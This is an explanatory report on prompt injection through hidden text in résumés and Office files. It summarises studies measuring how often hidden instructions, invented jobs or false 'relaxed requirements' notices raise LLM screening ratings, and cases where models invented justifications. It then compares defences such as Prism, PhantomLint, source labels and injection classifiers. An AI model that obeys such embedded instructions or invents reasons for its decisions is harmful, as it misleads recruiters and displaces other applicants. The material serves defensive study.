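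The study covers only PDFs. Most of its published examples use white or very faint text, and one has an instruction in one-point type at the bottom of the page. The study provides no evidence about Word's Hidden setting, because Word normally leaves text formatted that way out of a PDF. Nobody appears to have measured how many Word résumés contain hidden text.

The study also does not show whether hiding text helped anyone, because the files came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. One of the researchers works at HireEZ, which has a commercial interest in the subject because its products use both detectors.

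### What recruiters and platforms report

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, said it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and The Star doesn't explain how either company counted.

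The gap may partly arise because ManpowerGroup's figure covers hidden text of any kind, some of which is harmless. In the hireEZ study, the first stage flagged about 2% of résumés, and the language model then dismissed roughly half of them. Harmless text could therefore account for a twofold difference, but probably not a tenfold one.

Some applicants say hidden prompts helped them get interviews. A recent graduate applied for about 60 psychology jobs with an ordinary résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more and got six interviews and a job. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden instructions to a job board.

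The graduate sent her two batches of applications at different times and presumably to different employers, which could explain some of the striking difference in her figures. People also have more reason to talk about a trick if it worked for them. Recruiters, by contrast, know only about the hidden text they found.

### Does it change the ranking?

Controlled tests can answer this better because the researchers know what the model would have done without the hidden text. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The hidden text was either keywords taken from the advertisement, an instruction to rate the candidate highly, an invented job, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. Each model rated the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack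 succeeded if the rating rose.

| Model | Keywords | Instruction | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
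| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Keywords were the weakest method in ten of the twelve model configurations tested. The hidden skill lists that most applicants use are therefore usually the least effective way to influence a language model, although they may still get a résumé past a keyword filter.

The two GPT-5 mini rows differ only in how much the model reasons before it answers. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training made the GPT-5 models vulnerable, but that doesn't explain why the same model did so much better with more reasoning. An employer that screens thousands of résumés may well choose the setting with less reasoning because it is cheaper.

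The test also differed from a real upload because the researchers hid the text with HTML, and some of it was labelled as hidden. A model could have noticed these clues, whereas ordinary text extraction would have removed the formatting. Even so, the attacks worked on candidates whom three human reviewers had all rejected. The models agreed with the reviewers about 95% of the time on the clean résumé, but raised the rating in 42% of trials after an attack.

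Hiring is also a competition, so an applicant's gain depends on the other applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten synthetic applicants for an IT support job. The single sentence they added to a résumé either praised the applicant without naming any skill or told the model to rank the applicant above everyone else.

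When all ten applicants were equally experienced, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the applicant with the hidden text up an average of 4.2 places for praise and 4.1 for the command. The largest possible average gain is 4.5, because the average starting position among ten people is 5.5, so DeepSeek was putting that applicant first nearly every time. GPT-4o mini moved the applicant up an average of only 0.6 places for praise but 2.4 for the command.

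In a second pool of ten applicants, half had ten years of experience and half had five. When DeepSeek ranked them, the order raised a less experienced applicant by 6.5 places. If the more experienced applicants would otherwise have held the top half of the list, that is a jump from about eighth place to first or second. But the advantage disappears as others add the same sentence. In the pool of equals, the gain with DeepSeek approached zero once about eight of the ten applicants had done so.

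A hidden instruction can also distort the reasons a model gives a recruiter. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, put white text in the CV of a supermarket cashier with a business degree who was applying for a data science job. Two versions of Qwen3 30B recommended a candidate with a relevant doctorate when the CVs were clean, but switched to the cashier when the hidden text was added. The standard version's explanation included made-up technical experience, which a recruiter could check. The reasoning version's explanation was that a native German speaker would fit in better at the Mannheim office, which is harder to disprove. This was a small case study, so it doesn't show how often models produce either kind of explanation.

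The most recent test, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), used synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. Three of the four models frequently followed instructions embedded in a résumé when the application had no protection. The study reports that separating the résumé's text from the application's instructions cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. But the benefit depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the embedded instructions once it had a simple warning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them even when the application also marked every gap between words in the résumé.

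Roy and colleagues also examined 93 cases in which an embedded instruction or an unauthorized user's request reversed a decision. In all of them, the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction. A recruiter who compares the justification with the résumé therefore has some chance of noticing a problem, though the justification can also sound plausible, as it did for Wirth's cashier.

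None of these four studies tested a commercial hiring product or the strongest models of late 2026. Wanjura and colleagues found that an instruction hidden in a paper barely changed the grades from three stronger models. A simple hidden instruction would probably help an applicant little if the employer used a model like these, but it could still help a lot if the employer used a small model or one configured to keep costs down. Even a model that ignores hidden instructions could still believe hidden text that lists an invented job.

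### Self-defence or deception?

Applicants who hide text say they are responding to automated screening. Razak argued that if recruitment agencies may use AI to screen CVs, an applicant may use it too. Tom Oliver, who wrote the line Taylor found, said no human was reviewing the applications and he just needed a first chance.

Part of this complaint is well founded. Under the whole-word rule in the example, an applicant who writes "ML" gets no credit for "machine learning". The keywords may also be poor evidence of ability. *Decision Traces* (2026) found that 70% of 3,597 résumé keywords in an insurance company's hiring data were associated with worse sales results. The data cover only one employer and one kind of job, but they support applicants' claim that keyword screening rejects good people. In a Greenhouse survey, 87% of job seekers said it was important for employers to be open about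 their use of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that this openness is largely missing.

Employers reply that hidden text is dishonest. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and wants candidates who present themselves honestly. Keyword padding also doesn't indicate ability, since *Decision Traces* found that agents with longer keyword lists sold slightly less.

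The strongest argument against hiding text in a résumé is that a candidate who moves up a ranking pushes someone else down. That person may be better qualified and just as badly served by the software. Hidden text also doesn't protect applicants as a group, because it stops working when most of them use it.

Unfair screening also doesn't explain why the text has to be white. A keyword matcher gives the same credit for black text, so an applicant who has the required skills can list them openly in the employer's own words. White text saves space and keeps the page tidy, which is a fair reason to hide a list of genuine skills. That reason doesn't justify hiding an invented job or an order to ignore the other candidates, which the applicant hides so that a person won't see it and object.

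### Getting caught

The consequences depend on who finds the text. Park rejects candidates who hide it, and some companies do so automatically. At least one recruiter turned Razak down after finding the instructions. Taylor phoned Oliver, who apologized and laughed about it. Oliver didn't get the job, though the article doesn't say whether the hidden line was the reason. Taylor said some managers admire the trick as original thinking and others consider it deceitful.

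The graduate who found work stayed anonymous in the article because her employer doesn't know what she did. Wake Forest University's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (2025) warns job seekers that, according to recruiters, they could lose an interview or a job for using hidden prompts. None of these sources reports what share of the applicants who get caught lose the opportunity.

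Automatic rejection also harms applicants who did nothing wrong. If 86% of the hireEZ detector's flags were correct across both collections, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés came from innocent applicants. Asking the screening model to reject cheaters can be worse. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone trying to cheat, the share of unaltered résumés it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%.

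In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached. Barach points out that unusual formatting often comes from the templates and tools available to an applicant, so false alarms will probably affect some applicants more than others. A recruiter who sees the hidden words can tell a leftover watermark from an invented job, and can ask the applicant about anything unclear.

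## Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to scan each file for features that can hide text and hold back any file that has them. For some features, this would hold back most of a company's ordinary documents. Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 real presentations and off-slide text in 5%. Of 1,000 Word files, 7% had text formatted as hidden and 56% had a footer, which many extractors drop.

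Liu and colleagues searched 4,263 ordinary files for their 21 mechanisms and found at least one in 17.5% of them. Five mechanisms were common, including image alternative text, links whose text differs from their address, and fallback branches in Word. Each of the other sixteen appeared in fewer than 2% of files of its format, and six of those never appeared.

### When a flag is useful

Suppose a company receives 10,000 Word files, and attackers have put a false claim in a hidden run in ten of them. If 7% of the honest files also have hidden runs, a scan for hidden runs flags about 700 harmless files, and a reviewer has to open 71 files for each attack found. At a rate of 2%, the reviewer opens 21. Li and Liu and colleagues found rates on either side of this range, so a company should measure its own files before deciding whether the scan is worth running.

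The same scan works better for off-page text boxes, table descriptions and PowerPoint's hidden shapes, which are among the sixteen rare mechanisms. If a feature never appeared in 2,000 files, it probably occurs in less than about 0.15% of files, so flagging it would probably cause fewer than about 15 false alarms per 10,000 files.

A scan for speaker notes would flag about 7,100 of 10,000 presentations. Alternative text is less common, but flagging it gives almost no indication of whether a description is malicious, because legitimate and planted descriptions use the same attribute. Someone has to read the text and compare it with the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest scanning quickly for the rare features and checking the content of the common ones, though they haven't built such a system.

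### How Prism rebuilds the reader's view

Li's program, Prism, avoids judging whether hidden text is malicious. It works out what Office shows in the default view and gives the model only that. The first component, the static interpreter, reads the file without drawing it, in five steps:

1. Collect each piece of text, such as a run or a spreadsheet cell, from all the relevant parts of the file.
2. Remove what the default view hides, such as vanished runs, white text on a white page and headers that no section references.
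3. Convert stored values to the form Office displays. A spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 may appear as $1,000.
4. Put the text in order, using the file's own order for paragraphs and an estimate for Word's floating text boxes.
5. Join the pieces.

In the audit report with the hidden "un", step 2 removes it, so step 5 produces "authorized". In the pump manual, step 1 collects the footer that many extractors skip, so the pressure limit reaches the model.

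The standard doesn't determine the order of text boxes on a slide, so Prism uses its second component, the render oracle, which draws the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. A vision model then transcribes each image. If the two transcriptions have the same order, Prism uses that order. Otherwise, it reports the passage as ambiguous.

If the static interpreter has already determined which text is visible or how a number appears, the oracle doesn't override that result. This matters because the two drawing programs also have bugs, and one of them misread the number format in Li's spreadsheet.

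### What Prism fixes and what it costs

Li tested the static interpreter on 28 additional attack files, seven for each of four mechanisms: hidden text, omitted text, misleading number formats and split words. It recovered the reader's view in all 28. Three models then answered a question about each file. Text from ordinary extraction misled them in all 84 answers, while Prism's text misled them in none of 84.

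This is strong evidence that Prism's rules work for the features they cover, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Li designed both the rules and the files. The bound content controls and unsupported branches that Liu and colleagues found would be a harder test, but nobody appears to have run it.

Prism can replace an application's extractor or check the extractor's output and report differences. For coding agents, which choose their own tools, Li recommends using Prism as a check. The check flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those had real differences, such as text outside a slide.

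The 193 files came from the test collection of Apache POI, a programming library, and may not resemble a company's documents. In Li's larger collection, 7% of Word files had hidden text, which every extractor in the study returns. The check would probably flag at least those files. The flags would be accurate, but most would be for text that nobody planted.

The check can also miss reordered text because it ignores changes in the order of whole lines. It does this to avoid flagging slides whose authors added the boxes out of order. The reversed contract clause can therefore pass if each box counts as a line. Replacing the extractor avoids this problem because the oracle then supplies the order.

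The static interpreter takes about half a millisecond per file, while the oracle takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 21% of Word files need the oracle. For 100,000 Word files, that comes to about 70 hours if they are processed one at a time. Nearly every presentation needs the oracle, because 99% have several positioned text boxes and the standard defines no reading order for them. The static interpreter also doesn't yet handle notes, hidden slides and other places where a PowerPoint file can hold hidden text.

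Text too small to see is also unresolved, as Li's test with half-point type showed.

Even a perfect version of Prism would remove text that people want, such as speaker notes and alternative text, because Li's definition of the default view excludes them. An application could let the user ask for the notes, but it would then need another defence against prompt injection in them.

### Comparing extracted text with the page

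Murray's PhantomLint looks for hidden instructions without a separate rule for each way of hiding them. It first uses a small language model to compare the meaning of every block of text with a list of ten suspicious phrases, such as requests for a positive review. If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint draws that area of the page and runs text recognition on the picture. It reports the suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the picture.

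PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 test files, which covered nine hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents that had one. It did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.092%.

Murray found most of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list, which makes the tool's result on them less impressive. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the set. The papers' authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

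The phrase list keeps false alarms low, but it would probably also make PhantomLint miss a hidden sentence about a security certification. Without the list, PhantomLint would report all invisible text, including harmless leftovers and words that the recognition software misread.

PhantomLint reads PDFs and web pages, and Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF first. But Word normally omits text formatted as hidden when it creates a PDF, so PhantomLint could pass the PDF while the assistant reads the hidden text in the original .docx. A company that converts files for checking should give the assistant the converted copy rather than the original. The check is also slow, at about 68 seconds per conference paper.

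Giving the model images of the pages instead of extracted text removes text formatted as hidden and text boxes placed off the slide, without requiring a list of suspicious phrases. It also preserves the layout, but it removes link addresses, notes and alternative text. Near-white text may still reach the model if the model can detect fainter contrast than a person can.

### Labelling each passage with its source

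An extractor can instead keep the text and tell the model where it came from, as Liu and colleagues suggest:

```
[slide 4, on the slide]     MARKER-VISIBLE
[slide 4, speaker note]     MARKER-SPOKEN
[slide 5, hidden slide]     MARKER-BACKUP
```

Labels suit speaker notes and comments especially well, since users often want both. They also help with hidden claims, because the assistant can say that a figure appears only in a note and let the user decide whether to trust it.

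Labels that identify hidden text must stay attached to it until the model reads it. A company that splits documents into passages for search must label every passage, or the second half of a long note will look like ordinary text. The extractor also has to recognize hidden text before it can label it. It can identify a speaker note by the part of the file that stores it, but it has to determine the background colour before it can label white text as invisible.

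No published test shows how much labels reduce the harm from hidden content in Office files, and a model may still follow an instruction in labelled text if it sounds like the user.

### Word and PowerPoint's Document Inspector

Office already has a tool for removing hidden content, under File > Info > Check for Issues > Inspect Document. According to Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector*, the items it covers in Word include hidden text, comments, revisions, custom XML data, document properties, headers, footers and watermarks. In PowerPoint, they include comments, notes, off-slide content and objects formatted as invisible.

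Microsoft designed the tool for people about to share their own files. Someone who ticked every box to clean a supplier's file would also delete visible text. The pump manual would lose the pressure limit in its footer, and a contract would lose its reviewer's comments and record of changes. Microsoft recommends working on a copy because Office can't always restore what the inspector removes.

Removing custom XML data can change what a bound content control displays. Without that data, Word would probably show the old value saved in the document text. The reader and the model would then get the same figure, possibly the attacker's.

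Neither list has a category for alternative text or for white or tiny text, so a clean result rules out hidden runs but not the white text that job applicants and Måløy used. The inspector also misses covered text in both Word and PowerPoint, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Document Inspector Sniffs Out Hidden Data in Office Files*. Office Watch's *Document Inspector Office secrets in docs* suggests that the tool could at least warn about overlapping layers.

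### Defences at the model

Other defences leave the text in place and try to stop the model from following any instructions in it. In Copilot, Microsoft combines system prompts written to resist injection, a technique called Spotlighting that marks untrusted text, and tools that detect attacks.

Marking can be as simple as a delimiter before and after the document. A stronger version puts a special character between all the words, so the marking continues throughout the text. The benefit varies. Roy and colleagues found that one model kept following instructions in résumés marked this way. Marking causes honest users little trouble, except when they want the assistant to follow instructions in a file, such as a colleague's comments.

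An injection classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text is an attack. Since July 2026, Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 has included one for email. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender quarantines messages classified as malicious with high confidence before an AI assistant can process them. Microsoft's notice describes instructions in the messages themselves and doesn't mention Word or PowerPoint attachments.

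The security company Permiso found that text an attacker added to an email could change Copilot's summary, for example by inserting a believable security alert. EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack, also got past Microsoft's injection filter. Microsoft says in *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) that it continues to add protections to Copilot, so any single test result may soon be out of date.

Classifiers that check only text also block harmless documents. Murray's paper includes several real attacks as examples, so a text-only classifier would probably flag it. A company's security training slides could be flagged for the same reason.

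Like better training, marking and classifiers do little about hidden claims.

Confirmation requires the user's approval before the assistant takes an action such as sending a message or deleting a file. Embrace The Red describes the risk using Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta": an assistant that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside can leak that data. Requiring approval for outgoing messages restricts the outside communication. It doesn't protect against a misleading summary, which involves no action to approve. It gives little protection against a planted bank account number, since the user may approve the payment without checking the number elsewhere. If the assistant asks too often, people will also start approving requests without reading them.

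### Does a detector have to read the attack?

Måløy's objection that a model has to read hostile text before judging it also applies to detectors. The Next Web's *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (2026) quotes Måløy comparing this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. Adding a second model to watch the first only leads to "LLMs all the way down". According to iTnews' account of the argument, a detector that could recognize a sophisticated attack would also have to be about as capable as the model it protects.

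Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI-based detection.

The argument applies only to detectors that interpret the text's meaning. A program that checks a run for `w:vanish` also reads the hostile file, but no wording in the text can make it ignore that property. The program also doesn't need to be as capable as the model, because it only has to determine whether the reader can see the text.

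The instruction in Måløy's worm was white text on a white page, and rewording it didn't change its colour. A rule that removed text the same colour as its background would have stopped every version of that instruction before Copilot's model read it, whereas Microsoft's fixes still let the model read white text. The rule has to run before Copilot discards the formatting.

An attacker could respond by making the text slightly grey, placing it over a picture or printing it openly in a long appendix. Better visibility rules could catch some of the grey text and text over pictures, though Prism's trouble with tiny text shows how hard that can be. Visibility rules can't catch an openly printed instruction, and Måløy's argument holds there, as it does for speaker notes and comments that the user wants the assistant to read.

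The argument still partly applies to Prism. Its static interpreter never treats a document's text as instructions, but its oracle uses a vision model, and Li accepts that visible text might influence the order in which that model transcribes a page. Limiting what a detector can do reduces the damage from a successful attack. An attack that fools a classifier that can only return a score still gets through, but the classifier itself can't send anyone's files.

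Visibility rules are worth having even though they can't detect every attack, because they force an attacker to put the instruction where a person might see it. En Klype Salt advises customers to review each document before using it with Copilot and to check the result afterwards. Reviewing the document first does little against white text, but it could catch an instruction in black.

### The defences compared

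| Defence | Carriers | Hidden claims | Hidden instructions | Cost to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rare features | Hidden shapes, off-page boxes, table descriptions; hidden runs where they are rare | Flags the file | Flags the file | Delays harmless files and takes reviewers' time |
| Prism | Many in Word; reading order on slides; tiny text unresolved | Removes them | Removes them | Removes notes and alternative text; about 12 seconds for most presentations |
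| PhantomLint | Invisible text in PDFs and web pages; misses Word's hidden runs after conversion | Misses most | Flags those similar to its phrase list | About a minute per paper |
| Page images | Most text that isn't visible on the page | Removes them | Removes them | Removes notes, alternative text and link addresses; slower and more expensive |
| Source labels | Any carrier the extractor recognizes | Lets the assistant report where they came from | May weaken them | Very little |
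| Document Inspector | Hidden runs, comments, revisions, notes, hidden shapes, most off-slide text | Removes them | Removes them | Can also delete visible headers and footers, review comments and the record of changes |
| Marking untrusted text | All | Little effect | Makes them less likely to work | The assistant may ignore comments the user wants it to act on |
| Injection classifier | Any text it receives | Misses most | Blocks some | Blocks some honest documents |
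| Confirmation before actions | All | Helps only if the user checks the facts | Can stop harmful actions, but not misleading answers | Extra prompts, which people may learn to ignore |
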